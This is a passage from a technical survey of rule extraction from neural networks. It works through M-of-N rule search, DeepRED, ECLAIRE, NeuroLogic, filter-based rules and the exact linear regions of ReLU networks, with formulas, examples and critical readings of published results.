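The rule seems to have done no better than guessing, although the tool's developers thought the result showed potential. The published recall and support figures imply that the test set contained 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it did not, so CLIP was right on 67% of all the test images. The tree had 263,168 activation values to choose from and only about 350 training images, so it could easily find conditions that fitted those images by chance.

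## Rules only for the layers that allow them, attribution for the rest

A layer tree predicts the class from the states of a few hidden units, but it doesn't explain what turns those units ON. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tried to explain units in several networks with rules about the layer below. They found no rule that was both short and accurate for most hidden units, but they usually found one for the output units. They therefore proposed using rules for the last layer only, and attribution (which they call importance methods) for the hidden units that appear in those rules.

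### How the search works

The search explains one unit at a time. It looks for an M-of-N rule about the units that feed it, with conditions such as "unit 12 is at least 0.4":

1. Choose a threshold for the unit to explain, so that it counts as high or low on each image.
2. Choose a threshold for every unit that feeds it.
3. If a feeding unit has a positive weight, its condition is that it is high. If the weight is negative, the condition is that it is low.
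4. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
5. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M from 1 to N. Also try the two trivial rules, "always high" and "always low".
6. Keep the rule with the lowest loss, which combines error and complexity.

The thresholds come from information gain, which measures the impurity of a group of images by its entropy, $\mathrm{Ent} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, instead of by the Gini index. Here $p_c$ is again the share of class $c$. A threshold $a$ splits a set of images $S$ into $S^+$, where the unit's value is at least $a$, and $S^-$, where it is lower. The gain is the fall in average entropy:

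$$\text{gain}(a) = \mathrm{Ent}(S) - \frac{|S^+|}{|S|}\,\mathrm{Ent}(S^+) - \frac{|S^-|}{|S|}\,\mathrm{Ent}(S^-)$$

The classes for the unit being explained are the network's predictions, while the classes for the units that feed it are whether that unit is high or low. One unit can therefore have different thresholds in different rules.

Sorting the inputs by weight makes the search feasible. With 25 inputs, it leaves 325 rules plus the two trivial ones, compared with about 420 million if the conditions could be chosen freely. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019), the doctoral thesis on this method, proves that the sorted search still finds the best rule if the inputs are binary and every combination of them is equally likely. Real activations are correlated, so the search may miss the best rule.

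### Error against complexity

The error $E(R)$ of a rule $R$ is the share of test inputs on which it gets the unit's state wrong, which equals 1 minus its fidelity to that unit.

Complexity is the length of the rule when written out with only AND and OR. For example, "at least 2 of $a$, $b$ and $c$" becomes ($a$ AND $b$) OR ($a$ AND $c$) OR ($b$ AND $c$), which mentions six conditions. In general there are $\binom{N}{M}$ combinations of $M$ conditions each. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm and divide by its largest possible value for a unit with $n$ inputs:

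$$C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(K\binom{n}{K}\right)}, \qquad K = \left\lceil \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

The loss is then

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of complexity. At $\beta = 0$ the search returns the most accurate rule it can find, however long. At a very high $\beta$ it returns a single condition or a trivial rule.

Odense gives the example of a unit in the first layer of a network for Fashion-MNIST. Its input is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, so $n = 25$, and it counts as high when its value is at least 0.134. The most accurate rule is a 3-of-6 rule. Written out, it has 20 combinations of three conditions, or 60 conditions. The longest possible rule has $K = 13$ and $13 \times 5{,}200{,}300 = 67{,}603{,}900$ conditions, so the complexity is $\log 60 / \log 67{,}603{,}900 = 4.09/18.03 = 0.227$. On one test patch, four of the six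 conditions hold, so the rule predicts that the unit is high. The unit's value is 0.474, so the prediction is correct.

A higher $\beta$ leads to shorter rules for the same unit. The last column follows from the errors and complexities in the table.

| Rule | Error | Complexity | Lowest loss of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 0.061 | 0.227 | below about 0.18 |
| 2-of-4 | 0.077 | 0.138 | about 0.18 to 0.6 |
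| 2-of-3 | 0.100 | 0.099 | about 0.6 to 2.3 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.330 | 0 | above about 2.3 |

This measure probably overstates how hard M-of-N rules are to read. A 5-of-10 rule counts as 1,260 conditions, but its reader sees only ten.

### Comparison with an optimal rule learner

When the search finds no good rule, either none exists or the search has missed it. To find out how much it misses, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared it with CORELS, an algorithm that finds the provably best list of rules within set limits. They used small networks that rate used cars or predict where a protein sits in an *E. coli* cell, and measured accuracy as the rules' agreement with the hidden units.

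| Layer | CORELS: complexity | Accuracy | M-of-N search: complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 0.124 | 93.4% | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Cars, layer 1 | 0.04 | 87.3% | 0.031 | 85.4% |
| Cars, layer 2 | 0.053 | 99.05% | 0.057 | 98.4% |
| Cars, layer 2 | 0.079 | 99.42% | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| *E. coli*, layer 1 | 0.165 | 91.6% | 0.132 | 89.4% |
| *E. coli*, layer 1 | 0.287 | 92.6% | 0.189 | 90.2% |

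The M-of-N search loses between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points, and in the *E. coli* rows some of the gap comes from its shorter rules. So it doesn't miss much in small networks. CORELS is too slow to test whether this holds in large ones. It took 1,800 seconds to produce one of the results on the first cars layer, which has only 16 units, and it ran out of memory on a DNA network with 25 hidden units.

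### Three digit networks, layer by layer

The main experiment used three networks for MNIST with the same architecture: two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 filters, a layer of 128 units without a ReLU, and a softmax output layer, which turns its sums into class probabilities. One network had ReLU units in the convolutional layers. Another had tanh units, whose values run from −1 to 1. In the third, the hidden layers first learned to reproduce the input image, as an autoencoder does, and only the softmax layer learned to classify.

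Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules on the network's own activations in the layer below, so each score measures one layer's rules alone. If they had used the output of the lower layers' rules instead, errors in those rules would have distorted the scores higher up. Tested this way, the rules don't form a chain from the pixels to the class, which would also require a single threshold per unit.

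| Layer | ReLU network | Tanh network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | same lowest error as tanh, but longer rules | shorter rules | slightly easier than its layer 2 |
| 2, convolutional | same lowest error as tanh, but longer rules | 6.6% error at complexity 0.18, 8.4% at 0.048 | 6.1% error at complexity 0.144, 9.6% at 0.053 |
| 3, 128 units | harder than layers 1 and 2 | harder than layers 1 and 2 | easier than in the other two networks |
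| 4, softmax | short, accurate rules | short, accurate rules | no accurate rules of any length |

In layer 3, many inputs seem to have too little effect individually to be included in a rule but a large effect together. The tanh network may have fewer such inputs, because a tanh unit stays close to −1 or 1 when its input is far from zero.

### How easy the last layer is

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then extracted rules from the last layers of two more networks, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for the Olivetti faces, a set of portraits of 40 people.

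| Dataset | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Olivetti faces | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

The effect of a small penalty is largest for MNIST. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 takes a rule with about 90 conditions or more, while 0.06 is about that of a 3-of-9 rule. Yet accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. (The paper's text gives the average last-layer error for the MNIST networks as "0.013%", which is probably a slip for 0.013, since the table has an accuracy of 98.7%.)

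These accuracies are high partly because each rule answers only a yes-or-no question about one output unit, such as whether the image is a 3. If each unit is high only for its own class, a rule that always answers "low" is right for about 90% of MNIST images and about 97.5% of Olivetti faces. The MNIST rules avoid most of those errors, with an error rate of 1.3% each. But every image needs ten such answers, so up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong answer.

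The autoencoder is a more serious problem for the claim that last layers are easy to describe with rules. Its softmax layer has the same form and task as the other two, but the search found no accurate rules for it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez left the cause open, while Odense concluded that easy last layers are mainly a product of the training procedure. That fits Davel and colleagues' finding that training a classifier on class labels makes its hidden units specialise by class. Nothing in an autoencoder's training should make its units do this, so information about the class may be spread over many of them. If this is right, last-layer rules may also fail when only a new output layer is trained on top of an existing network, as is common.

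### Rules and maps for a face

Odense tried the combination of rules and attribution on the Olivetti network, which has 256 units in its last hidden layer. One person, with label 32, has this rule:

IF at least 3 of {unit 71 is high, unit 154 is high, unit 228 is low, unit 238 is low, unit 246 is low} THEN label 32.

The rule agrees with the network on every image. To explain the rule's conditions, Odense used LIME, an attribution method that divides an image into segments and blanks out random selections of them. LIME then fits a linear regression to the network's outputs and uses each segment's coefficient as its score.

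LIME explains a network's output, so to apply it to a hidden unit, Odense replaced the last layer with a single output unit connected to that hidden unit, with a weight of 1 and a bias of minus the threshold. For a "low" condition, the weight is -1 and the bias is plus the threshold. The new unit's sum is positive when the condition holds and negative when it doesn't, so LIME can produce a separate map for each condition.

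In one picture of person 32, all five conditions held, and Odense drew maps for three of them. These maps marked parts of the jawline and the area above the left eye, which LIME's ordinary map for label 32 did not. The ordinary map marked the area above the right eye, but none of the three maps did. Since the rule always matches the network, a region that matters for the label should matter for at least one condition. Perhaps the area above the right eye mattered for the two conditions without a map, but Odense suspected that LIME's settings caused the mismatch.

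The rule also lets us reason about changes to the picture. All five conditions are true, so the rule fails only if at least three of them become false. The right cheek mattered for two of the three mapped conditions, so changing it could break the rule if it also mattered for one of the other two. The chin mattered for only one, so changing it probably wouldn't break the rule. An ordinary map doesn't support this reasoning. The same method can explain why a picture is not of person 32, because the rule fails exactly when at least three of the five opposite conditions hold.

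The maps are less informative about what a unit detects in general. For unit 154 they varied from picture to picture, though they often highlighted the jaw and eyes. Odense also used an optimisation program to generate images that maximise each unit's value, which produced vague outlines of faces. The experiments cover one rule and a handful of pictures, and Odense describes them as a proof of concept.

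### Why the two studies disagree about hidden layers

Mouton and Davel needed only nine questions for the deeper hidden layers of their digit networks, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez found no good rules for most hidden layers. The networks were different, but the results differ mainly because Mouton and Davel predicted the class from a layer's states, while Odense and d'Avila Garcez predicted each unit's state from the layer below.

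In the small network from the first section, the class is easy to predict from the first layer, where a tree with one question classified four of the five example points correctly. But the unit $h_1$ is hard to describe with a short rule about the inputs, even though its formula is simple. It is ON when $x_1 > x_2$, while a rule can only compare $x_1$ and $x_2$ with fixed thresholds. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best M-of-N rule with one threshold for each input is "$x_1 \geq 1/3$ AND $x_2 < 2/3$", or an equally good 1-of-2 rule. Either is wrong for one input in six.

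A tree can also use only the most convenient units, while Odense and d'Avila Garcez average over both convenient and inconvenient ones, so a short tree isn't evidence that the units in it are simple. In the last layer, the two questions are almost the same because the units to explain are the classes themselves, and both studies found short rules there.

### Rules over convolutional filters

Later systems for image classifiers mostly extract rules that predict the class directly from the last convolutional layer, so the rules also replace the layers after it. Convolutional layers are practical for this because a filter's output is a grid of values that lines up with the image, showing roughly where the filter responded. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that single filters tend to detect local visual concepts, which makes them more suitable for rules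 than the units of a transformer.

*ERIC* adds up the absolute values in a filter's grid and counts the filter as active if the total exceeds the filter's average total over the training images. A tree-learning program then produces the rules. The tests used VGG16, which has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and sets of three kinds of road scene. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, 25 rules about 33 filters were 90.3% accurate, against 94.7% for the network. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the rules were only 69.6% accurate, against 90.9% for the network.

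To name a filter, the researchers looked at the ten training images that activated it most. Three filters responded mostly to streets, but one seemed to pick out walls, another cars and the third crowds. With these names, one rule became "IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street". A person wouldn't reason like that, but the rule works if the only alternatives are deserts and forests. Other filters were hard to name, and the researchers labelled one "TreesMisc".

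*ERIC* also chains rules through several layers, which Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided. Accuracy fell with each layer added, and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) automated the naming of filters. Its program takes the images that activate a filter most and keeps only the regions where the filter responded. It then compares these regions with human annotations that label every pixel with an object. Each object's score is its share of the pixels in the regions, and the program names the filter after the highest-scoring object and any other whose score is within a set margin of it. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets door".

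Their rules have a default and exceptions, as in "bathroom IF bathtub AND NOT bed, unless an exception applies", where a further rule defines the exception. In their tests these rules were fewer, more accurate and more faithful to the network than *ERIC*'s, although they had to take *ERIC*'s figures from its publications because its code is proprietary. Fidelity generally fell as the number of classes rose. For ten kinds of room, where the network was only about 70% accurate, they fitted the rules only to the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident.

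One filter may respond to several things, and several filters may respond to the same thing. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) therefore describes a variant of NeSyFOLD that groups filters with similar output grids before extracting rules. CoReX, the system in *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), uses attribution before learning rules, to choose which concepts they can include. It computes the relevance of each filter in the last convolutional layer and keeps the concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold. It then learns logical rules about which concepts are present and their relative positions in the image.

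Other researchers change the network to make it suitable for rules. In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) used a network that compares parts of an image with patches it learned in training. A reader can look at these patches, so the rules' conditions need no names. For ten species of bird, they extracted 71 short rules, with an average of 2.42 conditions each. The rules agreed with the network on only 70.37% of the test images.

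Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, went further and trained a layer especially for the rules. They replaced the output layer of a vision transformer with one whose units have values between 0 and 1. The training penalises values near the middle, keeps most units close to 0, and pushes images of the same class towards similar patterns. Rules over these units then classify the images, about 5% more accurately than the standard transformer. The rules are the last step of the new model, so their fidelity to that step isn't in question, but they explain only the new model and not the transformer it replaces.

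Naming the filters remains a bottleneck. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues point out in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* that *ERIC* needs a person to do it and NeSyFOLD needs annotated images, which most datasets lack. Their own rules refer to pixels and to small squares of the image, each with the probability that it belongs to a certain class, so a reader can see what a condition refers to without a name. However, the rule sets are large even for MNIST, and larger for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

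## Rewriting layer rules in terms of the input features

A condition on a hidden unit needs something else to explain it, such as a heatmap, a name or a set of example images. Some researchers avoid this by rewriting the rules until only input features remain. A doctor can read "IF the tumour's radius is at most 17 THEN benign" without a heatmap. The method works best for tabular data, whose columns have names. In an image, a condition on a single pixel means little, and the rewriting takes far more computation. Mouton and Davel considered it unsuitable for images for that reason and attached heatmaps instead, which also kept their trees small.

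Once the rules are written in terms of the input features, attribution is no longer needed to explain them. It can still help earlier, by selecting the features or units that the rules may use.

### Substituting one layer at a time

The first method of this kind tested on deep networks comes from Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016). It extends CRED, the tree-extraction algorithm from 2001, which handles only one hidden layer. DeepRED treats each class separately:

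1. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the values of the units in the last hidden layer, and turn its paths into rules.
2. List every different condition in these rules, such as "unit 2 > 0.5".
3. For each condition, fit another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat this for every layer down to the inputs.
5. Replace each condition by the rules that predict it, one layer at a time, and delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions along the way.

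Zilke and colleagues illustrate the replacement with an example from CRED. The rule for a class is IF unit 2 > 0.5 AND unit 1 ≤ 0.6. A tree over the inputs gives three ways for the first condition to hold: input 0 is above 0.5, input 0 is at most 0.5 and input 1 is $a$, or input 0 is at most 0.5 and input 1 is $b$. If the second condition can hold in two ways, the rule becomes 3 × 2 = 6 rules, one for each combination.

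In general, a rule with $q$ conditions, where condition $j$ has $N_j$ replacements, becomes $N_1 \times N_2 \times \dots \times N_q$ rules. Each replacement has several conditions of its own, so the product for the next layer has many more factors. Suppose every rule has three conditions and every condition has four replacements. One rule becomes $4^3 = 64$ rules with up to nine conditions each. One layer further down, each of those becomes up to $4^9$ rules, for a total of up to almost 17 million.

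Deleting contradictions reduces these numbers considerably, and Zilke and colleagues also limited their trees to a depth of ten and removed inputs the network didn't need. Even so, their MNIST network had only 15 hidden units and only distinguished the digit 1 from the other digits.

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) developed a faster version, REM-D, to classify breast cancers. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, REM-D replaces the tree-learning program C4.5 with the newer C5.0 and merges rules as soon as it generates them. This saves time and memory, but the number of rules can still grow exponentially.

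### How errors accumulate

Each tree in the chain only approximates the condition it replaces. As with $h_1$ in the small network, fixed thresholds on single features can't match a weighted sum exactly, and the error falls slowly as rules are added. For example, $h_2 > 1$ means that $x_1 + x_2 > 2$. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best set of $k$ rules of the form "$x_1 > a$ AND $x_2 > b$" misclassifies $1/(4k+2)$ of the inputs. One rule gets one input in six wrong, and it takes 25 rules to bring the error below 1%.

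Such errors add up over the layers. Suppose that a network has four layers and that the rules for each layer agree with it on 95% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all four sets are right on

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of inputs. The figure is 80% if the errors never fall on the same input and 95% if they always do. (Two errors can also cancel out, in which case the final class is still right.) High fidelity at each layer therefore doesn't guarantee high fidelity for the chain, which is why Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested each layer's rules separately.

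*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) rewrites the units exactly when all the inputs are categories, such as "married" or "single". Working forwards from the inputs, the algorithm lists the combinations of categories that turn each ReLU unit ON and the linear function that the unit then computes. The final rules always agree with the network, but there are too many to read. A network with hidden layers of six and three units, which predicted whether a person had a high income, needed 12,802 rules for the positive class, although the training data contained only 1,793 different positive examples. Keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example lowered fidelity to 99.2%.

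Exact rules are most useful for studying a network's mistakes. In Lal and Mithal's test on car ratings, a tree fitted to the network's predictions matched them on 95.1% of test cases, but on only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong. The percentages suggest that there were just 13 such cases, so the second figure is imprecise.

### One set of rules per layer

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the chain with an algorithm called ECLAIRE, which links each hidden layer directly to the output and to the inputs:

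1. Record the network's predicted class for every training example, along with the values of all hidden units.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a tree that predicts the network's class from that layer's values, and turn it into rules.
3. For each rule, note the training examples for which its whole IF part holds, and fit a tree that predicts this from the inputs.
4. Turn each path that predicts "true" into a final rule, with the same class as the layer rule.
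5. Pool the final rules from all layers. Every rule that applies to a new input votes for its class, and an input to which no rule applies gets a default class.

The third step prevents the explosion in the number of rules. DeepRED fits a tree for each condition and has to multiply the results, while ECLAIRE fits one tree for the whole IF part. If this tree has four paths that predict "true", the layer rule becomes four rules, however many conditions it had. ECLAIRE also makes only two approximations between the inputs and the class, however deep the network is. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right about 90% of the time, before any gain from the vote.

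The runtime has a polynomial bound. For $N$ training examples, $d$ hidden layers and at most $m$ units in a layer, C5.0 takes time proportional to $N^2 m$ at worst. A layer's tree can have up to $N$ paths, and each of these rules needs another tree, so the total is

$$O(d\,N^3\,m)$$

This is still steep, since twice as many examples can take eight times as long.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on two breast cancer tasks, which use the activity of about 1,000 genes to predict a tumour's receptor type (ER) or its tissue type, and on two particle physics tasks, MAGIC and MiniBooNE. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. "Tree on predictions" is a pedagogical baseline, a C5.0 tree fitted to the inputs and the network's predictions.

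| Task | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ER | REM-D | 92.3% | 1,573 | 5.4 | 155 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.7% | 48 | 2.8 | 61 |
| | Tree on predictions | 93.0% | 22 | 3.3 | 21 |
| Breast cancer, tissue | REM-D | 89.4% | 71 | 5.0 | 129 |
| | ECLAIRE | 89.4% | 30 | 2.5 | 54 |
| | Tree on predictions | 89.3% | 13 | 2.8 | 17 |
| MAGIC | REM-D | 81.1% | 3,617 | 5.4 | 356 |
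| | ECLAIRE | 87.4% | 396 | 3.8 | 58 |
| | Tree on predictions | 85.4% | 58 | 3.6 | 3 |
| MiniBooNE | REM-D | 87.3% | 1,183 | 5.2 | 2,981 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 5.8 | 2,931 |
| | Tree on predictions | 94.1% | 151 | 6.0 | 87 |

ECLAIRE is at least as faithful as REM-D on every task and usually needs far fewer rules. The exception is MiniBooNE, where REM-D's trees had to be heavily pruned for it to finish within the six-hour limit. ECLAIRE's rule sets are also more stable. On the ER task, the standard deviation of the number of rules was 15, compared with 2,936 for REM-D. Small changes in the training data can change a tree a lot, and substitution multiplies the differences.

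ECLAIRE gains only 0.1 to 2 percentage points of fidelity over the plain tree but has two to ten times as many rules, so the hidden layers contribute little on these tasks. On the tissue task, always predicting the most common type, which 91.3% of patients have, would be more accurate than any of the rule sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

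Hidden layers help more when no single feature is informative. In one artificial task, each example had ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depended on whether exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. Neither number alone helps predict the class, so a decision tree has no useful first split. A tree trained on the network's predictions found no rules and agreed with the network only 53% of the time. A trained network's hidden units can combine the two numbers, and ECLAIRE, which uses those units, reached 91.4% agreement with 87 rules, although four rules would describe the task perfectly.

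With many classes, ECLAIRE can do worse than the plain tree. In a task with 26 letters, its fidelity was 55.7% and the tree's was 60.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that each layer rule covers too few examples for a tree to learn when the rule holds. Treating the inputs as an extra layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7%.

### What merging loses

ECLAIRE's final rules consist of conditions on the inputs and a class, with no record of the layer they came from. A reader therefore can't tell whether the network separated two kinds of tumour in its first hidden layer or its last. A separate tree for each layer would show this. A program could easily label every rule with its layer, but the prediction would still come from a vote among rules from all layers.

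The layers also seem to be largely interchangeable for ECLAIRE. On MiniBooNE, using only every third hidden layer halved the number of rules and the runtime, with very little loss of fidelity. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare using several layers to a random forest, which averages many trees fitted to different versions of the same data. The final rules are therefore better evidence of which outputs the network gives for which inputs than of how its layers produce those outputs.

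### Attribution first, then rules

Attribution can also come before the rules, as in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández, 2023), which uses attribution scores to choose the features in each rule. The rules are fuzzy, so their conditions can be partly true. Labels such as low, medium and high cover overlapping parts of a feature's range. On a scale from 0 to 1 with these three labels, a value of 0.8 is high to degree 0.6 and medium to degree 0.4.

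For every training example, their algorithm ranks the features by attribution score. It then writes three candidate rules, using the top feature, the top two and the top three, each with the label that fits the example best. Every candidate gets a weight

$$w = \frac{M - M'}{M + M'}$$

where $M$ is the total degree to which the rule's conditions hold for examples of its class, and $M'$ is the same total for all other examples. Both totals give more weight to examples of rare classes. The algorithm discards rules whose weight is zero or negative. It also drops a rule if a shorter version is at least as reliable. For example, "IF feature 1 is low AND feature 5 is high" makes a longer rule that adds "AND feature 9 is low" unnecessary. Only the most reliable rules for each class remain, and a new input gets the class of the rule with the highest product of degree and weight.

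On the artificial task with ten random numbers, this produced five rules with at most three conditions each. Their fidelity was 93%, and all versions of the method did better than ECLAIRE. On the ER task, about 30 rules with two conditions each used only ten of the 1,000 genes on average. Aghaeipoor and colleagues tried DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two combinations of these, and the choice made little difference. Across six datasets, they found a significant difference between the fuzzy rules and ECLAIRE's in the number of rules but not in fidelity, although such a small comparison could miss a sizeable difference in fidelity.

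In the algorithm as Aghaeipoor and colleagues write it, each rule takes its class from the example's label in the data, not from the network's prediction. The network therefore affects the rules only through the ranking of features, so two networks that rank the features alike but classify some inputs differently would get the same rules. Fidelity can also be misleading here. On the tissue task, the two versions of the method with the highest fidelity had only two or three rules, too few to cover both classes properly.

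Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022), in *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, used attribution to remove features before running ECLAIRE. Their network classified 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, which they ranked in two ways. The first, contextual importance and utility (CIU), varies the features at random and records the effect on the output. They averaged its scores over about 10% of the training examples. The second adds a layer with one weight for each feature and uses the trained weights as scores. They then dropped the low-ranked features, retrained the network and extracted its rules.

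| Ranking used to drop features | Fidelity | Accuracy | Features in the rules | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 2 | 454 |
| Added layer | 98% | 96% | 3 | 1,200 |
| CIU | 94% | 90% | 3 | 391 |
| Features ranked highly by both | 92% | 90% | 1 | 607 |

The last set of rules is as short as possible. It classifies a tumour as benign if a measure of the dents in its cells' outlines is at most 0.14, and as malignant otherwise.

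The differences in fidelity don't show much. The test set had about 114 tumours, so the gap between 91% and 94% is three or four tumours. Each figure also refers to a different network, because the network was retrained after features were dropped. The 98% shows that the rules describe the retrained network well, but they may not describe the original any better. A network also may not need a feature that appears in its rules. When Contreras and colleagues removed the measure of dents and retrained the original network, its accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%, presumably because other measurements contain similar information.

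### NeuroLogic

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, apply attribution inside the network to choose the hidden units for their rules, and then connect those units to the input. Their method, NeuroLogic, starts from the ON and OFF states of a chosen layer:

1. For each class, find the units that are ON for at least 95% of its training examples, and keep those that are specific to the class.
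2. In the layer below, score each unit by its average contribution to the class-specific units, which is its activation times the connecting weight. Keep the units with the highest scores.
3. Choose a threshold for each of these units, so that it is usually above the threshold for the class and below it for other classes.
4. Record which of the resulting conditions hold for each training example of the class. Each different pattern becomes one rule.

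The third step is to choose the threshold $t$ that maximises the sum of two shares: the share of the class's examples with a value of at least $t$, and the share of the other examples with a value below $t$.

If the conditions are about the first hidden layer, connecting them to the input is simple. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ reaches a positive threshold $t$ exactly when

$$w \cdot x + b \geq t$$

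This is exact but hard to read when there are many inputs, so Geng and colleagues also approximate such conditions with limits on single features. For a small network that identified three species of iris, the rules over hidden units made the same predictions as the network on the training and test data. Rewriting them as limits on petal length and width gave an accuracy of 95.83%. An ordinary decision tree reached 96.67%, so extracting rules from the network had no advantage in accuracy for this task.

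NeuroLogic was also tested on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units, on which attempts to run DeepRED kept failing. It kept about 18 units per class but found an average of 1,637 patterns per class. The rules assign an image to a class only if it matches a pattern for that class and none for any other class. They were 89.38% accurate on test images, compared with 97.64% for the network.

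To connect these conditions to the pixels, Geng and colleagues arranged each unit's 784 weights as an image. Many looked like a digit or part of one, such as the upper half of a 5. They then replaced the exact condition with a count of the bright pixels at positions with high weights, effectively an M-of-N rule over pixels. This lowered accuracy to 83.44%. The new condition is easier to picture, but it differs from the one the unit computes, and there are still about 16,000 patterns, far too many to read.

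For ResNet50, a large convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, Geng and colleagues used the 15 units that contributed most to each class's output. Rules over these units were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network. Each unit averages a 7-by-7 grid of values that lines up with the image. They enlarged the grid, covered the region of the image where the values were high and checked whether the unit fell below its threshold. If it did, the region mattered for the rule's condition. They then compared these regions across many images and named what the regions had in common.

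One of the resulting rules is IF nose AND ears AND legs THEN English springer. It held for all 892 images of this breed, but Geng and colleagues don't report how many images of other classes satisfy it. Read literally, the rule describes almost any dog, and ImageNet has over a hundred breeds. Since the rules are 71% accurate, the conditions on the units must be more specific than the units' names. The names are also uncertain. Geng and colleagues say in one place that unit 1196 responds to the surroundings of garbage trucks, and in another that it responds to the trucks' bodies.

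## Exact rules and exact scores in ReLU networks

NeuroLogic's conditions on the first hidden layer translate exactly into conditions on the input, and in a ReLU network the same is true of every layer. Once the neurons' ON and OFF states are known, the network's computation is just multiplication and addition. The states of all the layers define an exact rule about the input, and the arithmetic gives the exact effect of each feature. Some researchers therefore think these networks don't need approximate trees or sampled attribution scores.

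### One formula for each pattern of states

In a network with two hidden layers, let $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ be the weights into the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output, with biases $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the binary encodings of an input $x$ at the two hidden layers. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(S_1)$ has the encoding on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it sets the OFF units to zero and leaves the ON units unchanged, just as the ReLU does for this input:

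$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{diag}(S_1)(W_1x + b_1)$$

$$h^{(2)} = \mathrm{diag}(S_2)(W_2h^{(1)} + b_2)$$

$$F(x) = W_3h^{(2)} + b_3$$

Substituting each line into the next gives $F(x) = Mx + c$, where

$$M = W_3\,\mathrm{diag}(S_2)\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(S_1)\,W_1$$

$$c = b_3 + W_3\,\mathrm{diag}(S_2)\,b_2 + W_3\,\mathrm{diag}(S_2)\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(S_1)\,b_1$$

A weighted sum plus a constant is called an affine function. The same $M$ and $c$ apply to every input with the same encodings in both layers, and the set of all such inputs is called a linear region. Each further hidden layer adds a weight matrix and a diagonal matrix to the product.

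In the small network from the first section, the output is simply $g$, so $W_3 = 1$ and $b_3 = 0$. For the input A = (2, 1), all three units are ON, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = -1 - 1 = -2$$

So $g = 2x_1 - 2$ near A. At B = (2, 3), $h_1$ is OFF, so the first 1 on the diagonal becomes 0. $M$ is then $(1 \;\; 1)$, $c$ is still −2, and $g = x_1 + x_2 - 2$. These formulas give 2 at A and 3 at B, as before.

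The conditions that define a region come from the same product, stopped early. Without $W_3\,\mathrm{diag}(S_2)$, it gives the values of the second layer before the ReLU as affine functions of the input, and a unit is ON where its function is above zero. Doing this for every unit gives all the regions of the small network:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g$ | Conditions on the input | $g$ before the ReLU | Examples |
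|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | ON | ON | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $x_1 > 1$ | $2x_1 - 2$ | A, D |
| ON | ON | OFF | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $x_1 \leq 1$ | $2x_1 - 2$ | C |
| OFF | ON | ON | $x_1 \leq x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ | B |
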